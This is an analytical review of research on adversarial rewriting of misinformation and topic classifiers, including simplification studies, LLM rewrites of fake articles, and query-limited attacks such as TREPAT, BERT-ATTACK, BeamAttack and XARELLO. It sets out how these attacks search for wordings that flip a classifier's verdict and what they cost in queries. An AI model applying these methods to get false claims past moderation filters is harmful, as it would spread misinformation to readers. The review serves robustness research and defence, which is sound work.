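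For the 2024 study, Anschütz and colleagues used sentence pairs from existing collections, in which people had either written the simpler version or matched it to its original by hand. They did not generate new simplifications because automatic rewriting can change a text's correct label. In an earlier experiment by other researchers, a program rewrote texts in the style of tweets, poetry or the Bible, and classifiers often changed their predictions. Readers then found that many of the rewrites had changed the correct label, so changing the prediction was right in those cases.

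| Language | Collection | Where the originals come from | Pairs | Levels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| English | Newsela | News articles | about 61,000 | 4 |
| German | TextComplexityDE | Wikipedia | 249 | 2 |
| German | DEplain | Online articles | 1,846 | 2 |
| Italian | Simpitiki | Wikipedia edits | 1,163 | 1 |
| Italian | AdminIT | Wikipedia and local-government sites | 736 | 2 |
| Italian | Terence and Teacher | Children's books and educational sites | 1,146 | 2 |

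A higher level is supposed to mean stronger simplification, but the collections define the levels differently. In Newsela, language experts rewrote news articles at four levels, from V1 (mildest) to V4 (strongest). In DEplain, the level depends on how difficult the original was. In Terence and Teacher, it depends on how many simplifying operations the annotators counted per sentence.

The researchers then ran each pair through ten ready-made classifiers from Hugging Face, a site where developers share trained models. The classifiers covered topic, sentiment, emotion, toxic comments and, in English only, fake news. The fake-news classifier is a version of RoBERTa with two possible labels, and its page on the site lists its accuracy as 100%. A perfect score often means that the test data contained an easy giveaway, so it is weak evidence of how the classifier handles other texts.

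This is a strict zero-query test because the people who wrote the simplifications knew nothing about the classifiers, and all the classifiers for a language were tested on the same pairs.

### How often predictions changed

The prediction change rate, the share of pairs in which the two versions got different labels, was around 20% on average and reached 50% on Newsela. The rate rose with simplification strength in all three languages.

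Benchmark accuracy did not predict consistency. The English topic classifier had 94% accuracy on its own test data but changed its prediction on more than 30% of pairs. The Italian one, with 57% accuracy and more than twice as many topics, changed its prediction on about 10%. Using a classifier on the kind of text it was trained for did not make it more consistent either. Most of the English classifiers were trained and tested on news, yet their predictions changed more often than those of the Italian sentiment and emotion classifiers, which were trained on tweets and tested mostly on Wikipedia, official and educational texts.

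The 50% can't be taken as the rate at which simplification changes verdicts on misinformation, because Anschütz and colleagues don't state which English classifier reached it. They plot the fake-news classifier's rate at each level as a curve but print no numbers.

It also matters how many labels a classifier has. A classifier that picked at random among *k* equally common labels would give the two versions different labels in this share of pairs:

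random change rate = 1 − 1/*k*

A classifier that picked labels uniformly at random would give the original and simplified texts different labels in 86% of pairs with the English emotion classifier's seven labels, 80% with the sentiment classifier's five, and 50% with two. A sentiment classifier that changes its label on half of all pairs is therefore unreliable but still much better than chance, whereas a two-label fake-news classifier with the same rate could be guessing at random.

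### What the changes depended on

Stronger simplification alters more text, so the amount of editing alone might explain its effect on predictions. To test this, Anschütz and colleagues divided the Levenshtein distance between the original and simplified texts by the length of the original, then compared the result with the number of classifiers that changed their prediction on that pair. The rank correlation was 0.34 for English and Italian and 0.35 for German, where 0 means no relation and 1 means that classifiers always changed more predictions on more heavily edited pairs. Pairs on which no classifier changed its prediction were the least edited. Among the rest, the average amount of editing levelled off or fell as the number of changed predictions rose.

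They conclude that the kind of edit and the choice of words matter more than how much was edited or removed. This seems right about editing, but the claim about removal doesn't follow. Deleting "not" from a sentence reverses its meaning with only four single-character edits, counting the space, while adding an explanation can take a hundred edits without changing the meaning. Edit distance barely measures lost content, so a weak correlation with it can't show that lost content was unimportant.

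Some changes were between labels that are hard to tell apart. The English sentiment classifier rates texts from one to five stars, and its rate of changed predictions fell by more than 20 percentage points when the researchers ignored one-star changes. Merging the five negative emotions into one label lowered the emotion classifier's rate by about five percentage points. The fake-news classifier has no neighbouring labels, so every change reverses its verdict, although a small shift in score may be enough to do this for a text near the threshold.

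Anschütz and colleagues also replaced every named entity, such as a person, place or organisation, with the same placeholder in both the original and simplified texts. The fake-news and emotion classifiers then changed their predictions less often, but the topic classifier changed its predictions more often, perhaps because a sentence without names gives fewer clues to its topic.

For fake news, a plausible explanation is that the classifier had learned to associate certain names with fake or genuine stories. Another possibility is that hiding the names removed most of what the classifier relied on. It may then have given nearly every sentence the same label, which would also lower the change rate. The masking also did not remove every difference in names within the pairs, because where the simplified version had dropped a name, only the original contained a placeholder.

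The most detailed results are for single operations and come from Simpitiki, a collection of edits that Wikipedia contributors had marked as simplifications, each labelled by hand as a split, merge, deletion or other operation. Among word-level edits, substitution changed the most predictions. Among sentence-level edits, merging two sentences had no effect on the topic and sentiment classifiers, while changing the order of information changed the predicted topic in almost 20% of cases. These results are all for Italian topic, sentiment and emotion classifiers. The study did not test splitting or substitution separately on misinformation.

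### GPT-3.5

Anschütz and colleagues also asked GPT-3.5 to label Newsela sentences, using the first 1,000 pairs at each level. They gave it one worked example and asked for topic, sentiment, emotion and "fake news: true or false" in a single answer. Simplification changed its fake-news labels much less often than the RoBERTa classifier's. On the other tasks, it was only slightly more consistent than the specialised classifiers, and on emotion it was almost as inconsistent as they were at the strongest simplification levels.

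GPT-3.5 might be better at recognising the same claim in plainer words. But a person reading single sentences from ordinary news articles would have little reason to call any of them fake, and a language model may behave the same way. If GPT-3.5 answered "false" (not fake) nearly every time, its change rate would be low whether or not it could recognise misinformation. The researchers don't report how often it used each label, so this explanation can't be ruled out.

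The model is long out of date, and nobody appears to have repeated the fake-news part of the experiment with a newer one. The group's 2025 study used GPT-4o-mini and three other language models, but on topic and sentiment classification.

### Whether a changed prediction is an attack

Anschütz and colleagues infer that an attacker could succeed up to 50% of the time just by simplifying a text. Their results don't support this for misinformation, which is a bigger problem than the uncertainty about which classifier reached 50%.

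The larger one is that Newsela is a collection of news stories rewritten for learners, with no false stories included on purpose. If the sentences come from ordinary journalism, the correct verdict on nearly all of them is "credible". A changed verdict can then mean one of two things:

- The classifier accepted the original and called the simplified version fake. This is a new false alarm.
- The classifier called the original fake and accepted the simplified version. This corrects a false alarm.

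Neither gets a false claim past a filter.

A classifier this unstable on genuine news is probably unstable on false news too, but an attacker needs false stories to be reclassified as genuine, and the prediction change rate doesn't record the direction of a change. If the classifier has learned that short, blunt sentences are typical of fake stories, simplification would change many verdicts on genuine news, all towards "fake", and would make a false story easier to catch. A high change rate on Newsela is therefore consistent with simplification either helping or hindering the attacker.

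Single sentences are also an odd thing to classify as fake or genuine, since one like "The council met again on Tuesday" could appear in either kind of story. A classifier still has to label it, and with no good reason for either label, a small change of wording may be enough to change the result. Whole articles contain much more evidence, which might make their labels more stable.

Anschütz and colleagues also assumed that each simplified sentence means the same as the original, because people wrote or matched the pairs. They acknowledge that strong simplifications sometimes leave out part of the original, and that earlier research found factual errors even in carefully made English collections. They suggest that such errors might be one reason why the English classifiers changed their predictions most. Matching by hand doesn't guarantee equal content either, because an editor who rewrites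 an article for beginners may split one sentence into three, and a pair may contain only one of them.

Finally, the experiment doesn't compare the simplified texts with rewrites that aren't simpler. An earlier study, which Anschütz and colleagues take as their starting point, found that language models gave contradictory answers to between 39% and 51% of prompts when researchers paraphrased them. Those prompts were fill-in-the-blank questions, so the numbers can't be compared directly. But without paraphrases that change the text as much while keeping the original reading level, nobody can tell whether the classifiers reacted to simplicity or to different wording. Anyone who wants to fix the classifier needs to know which it was, though this hardly matters to an attacker.

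The study does show that ready-made classifiers, including a fake-news classifier with a supposedly perfect score, often give different labels to a sentence and its simplification, even though nobody designed the simplifications to change the labels.

### The 50% drop in the earlier study

Van and colleagues had the labels that the 2024 study lacked. The results below are for MNLI, the sentence-pair task, and TACRED, a dataset for finding relations between named entities. They used both simplifiers, ACCESS and NTS, without adapting them, and trained the classifiers on ordinary text.

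| Task and classifier | Measure | Original | After ACCESS | After NTS |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNLI, BERT | Accuracy | 82.78 | 71.10 | 33.25 |
| TACRED, SpanBERT | F1 | 66.70 | 62.42 | 62.20 |
| TACRED, LSTM (an older type of network) | F1 | 62.70 | 59.95 | 60.47 |

Every score fell. Anschütz and colleagues cite this work for a performance drop of "up to 50%", but that figure describes only one result, the fall of 49.5 percentage points for NTS on MNLI. As a share of the original accuracy, that fall would be about 60%. On TACRED, neither simplifier lowered the score by more than 4.5 points.

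The most extreme figure is also the least trustworthy, for the reasons given earlier, and two other results add to the doubt. NTS did about as well as ACCESS on TACRED, so its output doesn't seem to be bad in general. On MNLI, accuracy stayed at 33.39% even after Van and colleagues added NTS simplifications to the training data, which should have helped if the only problem was that the style was missing from the original training data.

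The paper also gives examples in which simplification corrected the classifier's errors. In one pair, the first sentence begins by attributing a description to a witness. The classifier wrongly answered "neutral" on the original pair, but answered correctly after ACCESS deleted the attribution. In another pair, ACCESS garbled a sentence about whether articles on a website could be searched, and the classifier's answer still changed from wrong to right.

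### MUSS on topic and sentiment

The 2025 study by Anschütz and colleagues comes closest to a direct test of MUSS. Their 2024 data had no correct labels, so they could measure consistency but not performance. In 2025 they therefore started with labelled news texts in English, German and Russian and simplified them automatically. For MUSS, they used the version trained only on web paraphrases, with its default settings. Because it was slow, they simplified only fixed subsets of 760 and 970 texts from the two larger datasets.

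The table shows the accuracy of five models on the original English texts and, in brackets, the change in percentage points after MUSS simplified the texts. DeBERTa is a model related to BERT that the researchers trained on the original texts for each task. The other four are general language models that received only an instruction. An asterisk marks a statistically significant change.

| Model | News topic (4 labels) | Financial sentiment (3 labels) | Tech-news topic (5 labels) |
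|---|---|---|---|
| DeBERTa | 94.34 (−3.16*) | 86.08 (+0.41) | 76.32 (−1.01) |
| Aya Expanse 8B | 80.39 (+0.53) | 67.84 (−1.45) | 62.72 (−3.02*) |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 78.68 (+0.27) | 68.56 (−7.01*) | 44.84 (0.00) |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 80.26 (−0.79) | 78.76 (−4.74*) | 56.55 (−1.01) |
| GPT-4o-mini | 84.08 (0.00) | 80.72 (−3.19) | 65.74 (−0.75) |

Simplifying with MUSS lowers accuracy in ten of the fifteen results, but only four are significant, and most of the losses are small. Accuracy doesn't show how many predictions changed, because those that become wrong can be offset by others that become correct. The researchers published the simplified texts and the models' predictions, so someone could count the individual changes.

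Simplification may also have changed the correct label of a few texts. One of the researchers, an expert in simple language, compared 216 originals with their simplifications, 36 from each of six simplifiers including MUSS, without knowing which simplifier had produced them. In nine pairs (4%), the original label no longer applied to the simplified text. A classifier that labeled all nine of those texts correctly would lose about four points in a test that still used the original labels. Only two of the MUSS results, the losses of 7.01 and 4.74 points on financial sentiment, are larger than that. The comparison is rough because nine cases are few. MUSS was also one of the three simplifiers that preserved content best, so its share of changed labels may be lower.

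Simplifiers that make only one kind of change show more clearly what causes the losses. MILES only replaces rare words with common ones. It preserved content fairly well, yet it lowered DeBERTa's score on financial sentiment by 13.91 points, while MUSS caused no loss. In one example, a lexical simplifier changed "operates" to "works" in a sentence about a plant running at full capacity, and Llama 3.1 70B changed its answer from neutral to positive. This supports the 2024 finding that word choice matters more than the amount of editing, this time with labeled texts.

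Splitting sentences also matters, at least for some models. DISSIM restructures sentences by rule and doesn't replace words with simpler ones. With it, DeBERTa lost about 5 to 7 points on each of the three tasks, while Llama 3.1 8B gained 8 points on financial sentiment. The researchers left DISSIM out of the human check because, they argued, a purely syntactic system cannot alter meaning. In fact, splitting a sentence at "because" can remove a causal claim, though this would rarely affect the topic of a news story.

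A simplifier trained on medical texts caused the worst losses, lowering Llama 3.1 8B's accuracy on financial sentiment by 20.57 points. It also preserved the least content by the automatic measures, so the losses probably aren't due to style alone.

In the other two languages, simpler text often helped. When GPT-4o-mini simplified German news, Llama 3.1 70B became 7.88 points more accurate at identifying topics on one of the two German datasets. Aya Expanse gained 14.29 points on Russian news, from a very low starting accuracy of 32.02%. Anschütz and colleagues suggest that models fit the standard written style most closely in English, where they have the most training data. The 2024 method would miss these gains, because each corrected answer would have raised the prediction change rate and looked like a weakness.

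The researchers mention fake-news classification as a task where such errors would be particularly harmful, but they did not test it. They chose topic and sentiment because a simplifier can drop details without changing either. Topic is one of the easiest things to preserve in a rewrite. The truth of a claim, however, often depends on the details a simplifier can drop, so the results can't be carried over to misinformation.

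### One rewrite of a false article

Mehdiyev took 1,000 fake articles from ISOT, a collection used to train fake-news classifiers, and had GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 2.5 Pro each rewrite every article once. A panel of three judges, presumably also language models, then identified the 906 articles whose claim was preserved in all three versions. The comparison included only these articles.

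Of the four classifiers, a large DeBERTa model fell from an F1 of 0.985 to 0.738 on Claude's rewrites, and a large RoBERTa model fell to 0.857 on Gemini's. These drops took only one rewrite per article, with no search for weak points, and their size depended on which model did the rewriting. This is much better evidence for a zero-query attack than anything in the simplification studies, because the articles were false and a person or a program had checked that they stayed false in the same way.

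Mehdiyev's result isn't evidence about simplification. Mehdiyev describes the output as fluent text that keeps the claim, and attributes the problem to classifiers that learned from human writing. A general rewrite by a language model and a simplification by MUSS would both probably remove some of the lurid wording that gives fake articles away. But the general rewrite may also produce smooth newspaper prose, which could look more credible to a classifier than the original did, while MUSS would make the same article plainer and choppier.

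A direct test of MUSS would not be hard to run, because it could reuse Mehdiyev's design with MUSS in place of the three language models and people in place of the judges. It would also need a second set of rewrites that change the text as much as MUSS does without making it simpler, to separate the effect of plain language from the effect of any rewording. It should report changes from "fake" to "credible" separately from changes in the other direction.

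## Tests that search through rewrites with a limited number of queries

An attacker who can query the target classifier can try several rewrites of a text and post one that gets past it. TREPAT, which Przybyła and colleagues presented at the EMNLP conference in November 2025, automates this with a language model. It appears to be the only published attack on misinformation classifiers that includes an instruction to simplify. That instruction worked about as well as a plain request to rephrase.

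### How TREPAT works

TREPAT attacks a text in four steps:

1. It splits the text into fragments, usually sentences, and cuts long sentences at punctuation marks if each part keeps at least 60 characters. Small language models tend to leave things out of long sentences, while very short fragments give them too little context to keep the meaning.
2. A language model writes five new versions of each fragment.
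3. A program compares each new version with the original and breaks the difference into separate changes, each of which replaces one run of words with another.
4. A search applies these changes to the original text in different combinations and submits each combination to the classifier, until the verdict changes or the queries run out.

Przybyła and colleagues illustrate this with the sentence "The recent rise of food prices is resulting in widespread discontent." A small language model rewrote it as "The recent surge in food prices has caused widespread unease." The comparison gives three changes:

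- "rise of" becomes "surge in"
- "is resulting in" becomes "has caused"
- "discontent" becomes "unease"

Three changes can be combined in seven ways, so the search could test them all, but *n* independent changes give 2ⁿ − 1 combinations, which is more than a million for 20 changes. TREPAT therefore uses beam search. After each round it keeps only the five versions that most reduced the classifier's probability for the original label and adds further changes to those. If it runs out of changes, the language model rewrites the best version so far and the search continues from there.

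TREPAT discards any change that only adds or only deletes words, and any change that covers more than two-thirds of a fragment or a third of the whole text. These rules exclude much of what a simplifier normally does. TREPAT can't delete "only" or "in 2015" as a separate step, although it can still lose a detail when it replaces a long phrase with a short one. Even when the instruction is to simplify, the classifier receives the original text with a few plainer phrases in it, which is very different from the output of MUSS.

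The filter also removes many euphemisms. Language models often replace crude or toxic wording, which is common in texts related to misinformation, with polite versions that tend to stray too far from the original.

### The texts and the classifiers

TREPAT's tests use four target classifiers for each of the four tasks in the BODEGA benchmark. The BiLSTM, a small network with about a million parameters, learns only from the training texts for its task. BERT and the two Gemma models, with 2 and 7 billion parameters, learned from large amounts of general text before researchers fine-tuned them. The table gives the average text length from the TREPAT paper and the classifiers' F-scores from the original tests by Przybyła and colleagues.

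| Task | Words per text | Texts attacked | BiLSTM | BERT | Gemma 2B | Gemma 7B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Propaganda | 24 | 416 | 0.49 | 0.64 | 0.63 | 0.68 |
| Fact-checking | 41 | 405 | 0.75 | 0.94 | 0.97 | 0.97 |
| Rumours | 320 | 415 | 0.62 | 0.75 | 0.76 | 0.72 |
| Biased news | 709 | 400 | 0.71 | 0.75 | 0.78 | 0.76 |

Only the fact-checking classifiers are highly accurate, and even they are given the right evidence rather than having to find it. The rumour classifiers face an extra difficulty because they were trained on threads about five news events and tested on threads about a sixth, the 2015 attack on *Charlie Hebdo*.

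BODEGA lets an attacker change any part of the input, including the evidence in fact-checking and other people's replies in rumour detection. Przybyła and colleagues defend this by pointing out that vandals alter Wikipedia and that anonymous accounts can post replies. But someone who only wants to get a false claim past a filter usually doesn't control the evidence or other people's replies.

TREPAT uses this freedom. In one of its fact-checking examples, the claim is that Colin Kaepernick starts for the San Francisco 49ers, and the evidence is that the team selected him in the 2011 draft. TREPAT rewrote only the evidence, which now states twice that "the 2011 nfl draft" selected him and no longer mentions the team. After this change, a classifier could reasonably stop finding support for the claim.

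### Asking for a simpler text

Przybyła and colleagues first compared six language models with between 1 and 9 billion parameters as rewriters. None was best on every task, and the smallest had the highest average score (0.209). They chose OLMo 7B, which averaged 0.204, because its developers had released it more openly than the others. All six are far weaker than today's leading models, but the larger ones had no clear advantage, which suggests that using a model that writes better wouldn't necessarily make the attack more successful in this set-up.

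They then gave OLMo six different instructions, using 400 development texts per task and 50 queries per text. These are the BODEGA scores, averaged over the four target classifiers:

| Instruction | Propaganda | Fact-checking | Rumours | Biased news | Mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| INFORMAL | 0.2631 | 0.3242 | 0.1298 | 0.1780 | 0.224 |
| FORMAL | 0.2400 | 0.2939 | 0.1493 | 0.1525 | 0.209 |
| SIMPLIFY | 0.2400 | 0.2909 | 0.1344 | 0.1567 | 0.206 |
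| CHANGE | 0.2478 | 0.3016 | 0.1286 | 0.1453 | 0.206 |
| REPHRASE | 0.2420 | 0.3035 | 0.1313 | 0.1420 | 0.205 |
| PARAPHRASE | 0.2361 | 0.3027 | 0.1221 | 0.1466 | 0.202 |

SIMPLIFY and REPHRASE differ by 0.001, which is far too small to mean anything. SIMPLIFY came second on rumours and biased news and last on fact-checking. It may have come last there because many of FEVER's cues are already plain words, but the gaps between instructions on that task are also small.

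The similar scores don't prove that simplicity has no effect. The SIMPLIFY and REPHRASE instructions differ by a single word, and both tell the model to change as little as possible. A model that follows that limit will make much the same light edit in either case. The search then breaks up the rewrite and keeps only the pieces that help the attack, which removes still more of the difference. A fair test of plain language would have the model simplify the text thoroughly and then submit the whole rewrite to the classifier.

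The INFORMAL instruction worked best on three tasks and FORMAL on the fourth. Przybyła and colleagues observe that the best instruction was always the one that moved the text away from its original style. News articles and Wikipedia sentences became more casual, while tweets became more formal. This fits the idea that classifiers depend on the register of their training texts. It also makes it plausible that simplification plays a role, since some informal rewrites are simplifications. In one example, TREPAT changed "failed to recall" to "forgot", which MUSS could easily have done, and "know nothing at all" to "don't have a clue", which is a change of tone.

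The paper doesn't give the share of verdicts that each instruction changed, but the published scores allow a rough minimum. The character-similarity term in the BODEGA score is never above 1, so the share of changed verdicts must be at least about the BODEGA score divided by the average semantic similarity. For SIMPLIFY on fact-checking this is

0.2909 ÷ 0.7899 ≈ 0.37

The same calculation gives about 32% for propaganda, 17% for biased news and 15% for rumours. These are the closest available figures to a success rate for simplification against misinformation classifiers, but they come from lightly edited texts after up to 50 queries and count changes in both directions.

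### Results with 50 queries

For the main tests, Przybyła and colleagues used the best-performing instructions, FORMAL for rumours and INFORMAL for everything else, so none of the results below come from the SIMPLIFY instruction.

The tests covered two versions of TREPAT. The stepwise version follows the procedure above. The other, called "TREPAT-simple", uses the language model's rewrites of fragments directly, without breaking them into small changes. "Simple" refers to the procedure, not the language of the rewrites. The table shows the share of BERT's verdicts that each attack changed.

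| Attack | Propaganda | Fact-checking | Rumours | Biased news |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TREPAT, whole rewrites | 56% | 64% | 17% | 30% |
| TREPAT, stepwise | 39% | 44% | 14% | 19% |
| BERT-ATTACK | 35% | 31% | 5% | 0% |
| BERT-ATTACK, random word order | 35% | 17% | 6% | 11% |
| BeamAttack | 24% | 10% | 4% | 0% |

The last three attacks, included for comparison, replace single words. Whole rewrites changed the most verdicts on every task. This is a little surprising, because Przybyła and colleagues built the stepwise version after finding in early tests that the model's rewrites were usually not much use without changes.

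On propaganda, the extra successes seem to come with a large loss of meaning. A propaganda text is one sentence, so rewriting a fragment can replace most of it. The whole rewrites had a semantic similarity of only 0.54, compared with 0.71 for the stepwise version. Against Gemma 7B, whole rewrites changed 75% of propaganda verdicts with a similarity of 0.41, close to the 0.38 of the paraphrasing program SCPN. Changing a verdict is not very impressive when the text has lost that much of its content.

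On news articles the opposite is true. Even a "whole rewrite" changes only fragments of the article. The average character similarity was 0.98, so the changes in a 709-word article amount to roughly 16 words. The stepwise version changed fewer than half as many. Simplifying the whole article would alter it far more, and these results don't show how that would affect the classifier's verdict.

The newer and larger classifiers were not consistently harder to attack. Whole rewrites changed 55% of Gemma 7B's fact-checking verdicts, compared with 64% for BERT and 79% for the BiLSTM. But on rumours, they changed 22% for Gemma 7B and 17% for BERT. One of the two TREPAT versions had the highest BODEGA score in 15 of the 16 combinations of task and classifier, counting one tie. The exception was propaganda with Gemma 7B, where BERT-ATTACK scored 0.250 and the stepwise version scored 0.238.

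All these figures include changes in both directions, which the TREPAT paper does not report separately. Only about a third of the propaganda and rumour texts are non-credible, so many of the changes may be new false alarms.

The original BODEGA tests also report results separately for misinformation that the classifier had initially caught. With no limit on queries, BERT-ATTACK changed 44% of BERT's verdicts on all rumour threads, but 69% on rumours that BERT had initially caught. In fact-checking, it changed 77% of verdicts on all claims, but 62% on refuted claims that BERT had labelled correctly. If TREPAT behaves similarly, its 64% on fact-checking overstates how often it would get a false claim past the classifier, and its 17% on rumours understates how often it would get a rumour through.

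### Why the query limit reverses the ranking

BERT-ATTACK does very well when it can query the classifier as often as it likes. This is its record against BERT:

| Task | Verdicts changed, no limit | Average queries, no limit | Verdicts changed, 50 queries |
|---|---|---|---|
| Propaganda | 70% | 80 | 35% |
| Fact-checking | 77% | 147 | 31% |
| Rumours | 44% | 774 | 5% |
| Biased news | 96% | 648 | 0% |

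News articles are the easiest texts to attack when queries are unlimited but the hardest when they are limited, because BERT-ATTACK uses its first queries to find out which words matter most. It removes each word in turn and records how far the classifier's score falls. It then uses the language model BERT to generate replacements and tries them. The first stage takes about one query per word, so on a 709-word article BERT-ATTACK uses up its 50 queries before it has replaced anything.

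When queries are unlimited, long articles are easier to attack because they offer more words to replace and a small change rarely disturbs the overall message. Rumour threads are also long, but even an unlimited search often fails on them, possibly because their posts contain many separate hints about credibility.

Przybyła and colleagues tried to make the comparison fairer by having BERT-ATTACK replace randomly chosen words immediately, instead of ranking them first. This raised its success on news from 0% to 11% but nearly halved it on fact-checking, where the ranking had been worth the queries it used. Random choice also wastes queries on words that make no difference. Some of these may lie beyond the 512-unit input limit of the BiLSTM and BERT classifiers, since many articles are longer than that.

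TREPAT skips the ranking stage. Its language model proposes changes without querying the target, and a single query can test a rewritten phrase or sentence, so the attack needs fewer queries. Based on the published averages, and assuming that every failed attack used all 50 queries, successful whole rewrites on fact-checking took about 12 queries each. Successful BERT-ATTACK runs took about 39, nearly the number of words in the average text.

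BeamAttack has a different problem. It also ranks the words first, but then it keeps several partly altered texts and tries several replacements on each. Its cost is roughly

queries ≈ *n* + *b* + (*d* − 1) × *k* × *b*

where *n* is the number of words in the text, *b* the number of replacements it tries at each place, *k* the number of partial versions it keeps, and *d* the number of words it has to change. Przybyła and colleagues set *k* and *b* to 10, the lowest values that its developers had considered. A 24-word sentence then needs about 34 queries if one replacement is enough, and about 134 if it takes two. With a limit of 50, BeamAttack can succeed on such a sentence only when a single word decides the verdict.

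They also ran the attacks with limits of 10, 50, 100 and 250 queries and averaged the BODEGA scores over all tasks and targets. Both versions of TREPAT were clearly ahead at limits from 10 to 100, the range they consider realistic for one social media account in a day. At 250, BeamAttack's wider search began to help. They concede that someone could probably adapt BeamAttack to small limits better than they did, so part of TREPAT's lead may come from comparing it with methods designed for other conditions.

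### What a success rate near 100% costs

The highest success rates come from an extended version of BeamAttack. *Robustness of Misinformation Classification Systems to Adversarial Examples Through BeamAttack* (Fazla, Krauter and colleagues, 2025) lets the search delete a word instead of replacing it, or leave a word unchanged if no replacement helps. It also tests LIME as a second way to find important words. LIME submits hundreds of altered copies of the text to the classifier and estimates from the results how much each word contributed to the classification.

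They tested it on the four BODEGA tasks and a set of social media messages about COVID-19. The targets were a BiLSTM, BERT and a version of RoBERTa with extra training on adversarial examples. The abstract gives a success rate of over 99%, but the count in the paper's analysis is 6,503 successful attacks, or 97.16%. On fact-checking and biased news, the success rate was 100% after rounding. The lowest rate was 80%, on rumours with BERT as the target.

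| Task | Verdicts changed, BERT | Average queries, BERT | Verdicts changed, RoBERTa | Average queries, RoBERTa |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Propaganda | 98% | 1,373 | 97% | 10,287 |
| Fact-checking | 100% | 1,391 | 100% | 499 |
| Rumours | 80% | 10,619 | 87% | 15,458 |
| Biased news | 100% | 4,328 | 100% | 4,597 |
| COVID-19 | 98% | 2,629 | 100% | 6,491 |

At 50 posts a day, the 10,619 queries for an average rumour thread would take seven months, and the rumour would be of little use by then.

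Many of these queries go into making the result look closer to the original. In a small test with 30 propaganda sentences and RoBERTa as the target, keeping 10 partial versions changed 93% of the verdicts, with about 530 queries per sentence. Keeping 20 changed all of them, with about 1,330. Keeping 100 took 16,500 queries and could not raise the success rate any further, but it raised the BODEGA score from 0.47 to 0.55. On fact-checking with BERT, using LIME raised the score from 0.78 to 0.80 and the average number of queries from 733 to 5,520.

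An attacker who cares only about the classifier's verdict can therefore succeed with far fewer queries than the main results suggest, but still needs many more than TREPAT's 50.

The replacement words have little to do with simplification. The search inserted "facts" in 559 cases and "advertisement" in 488, probably because these words push the classifier strongly in one direction or the other. It changed "Rage Against the Machine stopped being together" to "Rage Against the Machine stopped being pants". BeamAttack takes its candidates from a language model that suggests words likely to fit the sentence, without checking that they mean the same as the word they replace. Human judges in a competition read a sample of its output and found that very few texts had kept their meaning.

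A 97% success rate for this attack is therefore weak evidence about simplification. It means that almost every text has some nearby wording that changes the classifier's verdict. It is harder to establish whether any of those wordings still make the same claim, and whether an attacker could find one with few queries.

### Learning from earlier attacks

A limit on queries per text hinders attackers less when they attack the same classifier repeatedly. XARELLO, introduced in *Know Thine Enemy* (Przybyła, McGill and Saggion, 2024), was built to imitate such an attacker. It uses reinforcement learning, in which a program tries actions and learns from rewards. Each action replaces one word or part of a word, and the reward is larger when the replacement moves the classifier's score further.

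After practising on a classifier, XARELLO changed 99.5% of BERT's fact-checking verdicts with an average of 7.4 queries per text, while BERT-ATTACK changed 77% with 147. XARELLO also changed 96% of the verdicts on propaganda with 30 queries. It did worse on long texts, changing 58% of the verdicts on biased news with 564 queries.

The 7.4 queries don't include those XARELLO made during practice. It went through 3,200 fact-checking texts 20 times and could make up to 25 attempts on each text in each pass. With these settings, practice took between 320,000 and 1.6 million queries. An organisation with many accounts might collect some of this experience over years of posting, but part of it would become useless if the platform updated its classifier in the meantime.

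XARELLO's word choices are more relevant to simplification than its success rate. The researchers examined 67 propaganda sentences that BERT had detected before the attack but missed afterwards. XARELLO often replaced emotive or specific words with general ones, frequently "new" or "big". In one sentence it changed "injustice" to "work". It learned to prefer common words because they worked, without being instructed to, which supports the idea that propaganda classifiers rely on loaded vocabulary and that plainer words can hide propaganda from them.

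These replacements only partly resemble a simplifier's. About half of them made the sentence ungrammatical, and many of XARELLO's other changes produced words that don't exist, such as "hypoclipically" for "hypocritically". A simplifier would also choose a plainer word with a similar meaning, unlike the replacement of "injustice" with "work".

### When the classifier returns only a label

TREPAT, BERT-ATTACK, BeamAttack and XARELLO all use the classifier's continuous score. With the toy classifier from earlier, an attacker who sees scores would learn that "hid" and "terrible" each help a little, so they would combine them. If they saw only labels, they would get "not credible" for each and have no particular reason to try the two together.

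Przybyła and colleagues chose to rely on the classifier's score partly for ethical reasons. A platform testing its own classifier has the score, while a user typically learns only that the platform rejected the post, so TREPAT is more useful to the defender. Because they return scores, TREPAT's 50 queries also provide more information than 50 real submissions would. Nobody appears to have published TREPAT's success rate with labels alone. It would probably fall most for the stepwise version, which needs the score to identify which small changes are helping. Rewriting a whole fragment is more likely to change the verdict in a single step.

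A transfer-based attack would avoid a query limit by searching against a substitute classifier. Whether it works depends on how far classifiers share weaknesses. In the BODEGA paper, Przybyła and colleagues expect attacks on BERT to carry over to other systems built on it, but in the XARELLO paper the same group writes that adversarial examples work only on the classifier they were found for. Neither paper tests this on its own texts. If the examples did carry over, a query limit would offer little protection.

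Newer attacks try to work from labels alone. *Agentic Adversarial Rewriting Exposes Architectural Vulnerabilities in Black-Box NLP Pipelines* (2026) uses language models to rewrite inputs to multi-component fact-checking systems. The attacker sees only the final verdict, is limited to 10 queries and must preserve the input's meaning. These conditions are much closer to an ordinary user's than TREPAT's are.

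*LBA* (2026) also uses only labels and few queries, but it attacks classifiers of reviews rather than misinformation. On long Yelp reviews, with language models as the classifiers, its rewrites had 11.74% higher semantic similarity and a 12.39% lower rate of changes than those of the second-best method. Its results kept improving with more queries. Searching with labels alone is evidently possible on long texts, but a review's sentiment is easier to preserve than the exact content of a false claim.

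### Language models as targets

The largest classifier attacked in the TREPAT tests has 7 billion parameters, but a platform could now use a much stronger general model. *From Insight to Exploit* (2025) uses GPT-4o and Llama 3 70B both to classify texts and to attack them. One of its four tasks uses fake news from the LIAR dataset. It also tests whether texts that fool one classifier fool others, which the BODEGA and XARELLO papers do not.

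*A Layer-wise Study of How Style Rewriting Breaks the Calibration* (2026) tests language models without special training in detecting fake news. It uses fixed sets of articles in rewritten styles. On the most damaging of four such sets, accuracy was significantly below 50% for every combination of model and dataset. With a Llama model on the LUN dataset, accuracy was about 37% on two of the sets and 59% on the other two.

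Random guessing would give 50%, so the rewriting systematically pushed these models towards the wrong answer, which they tended to give with high confidence. The study links the errors to emotionally charged rewrites. Simplification usually makes a text less emotional, so it might be less likely to get a true article classified as false, but it could help a false one pass as true.

As with the toy classifier, success also depends on how close each text was to the threshold at the start. *Adversarial Attacks Reveal Divergent Deception Competence in Humans and Generative Language Models* (2026) accounts for this in an experiment on the related task of detecting deception. People and a language model paraphrase truthful and deceptive statements step by step, trying to change a classifier's verdict. The tests of TREPAT and BeamAttack report final verdicts without separating texts by starting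 score, so they can't show how much of the success came from texts that started near the threshold.

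## Tests on systems that check claims against evidence

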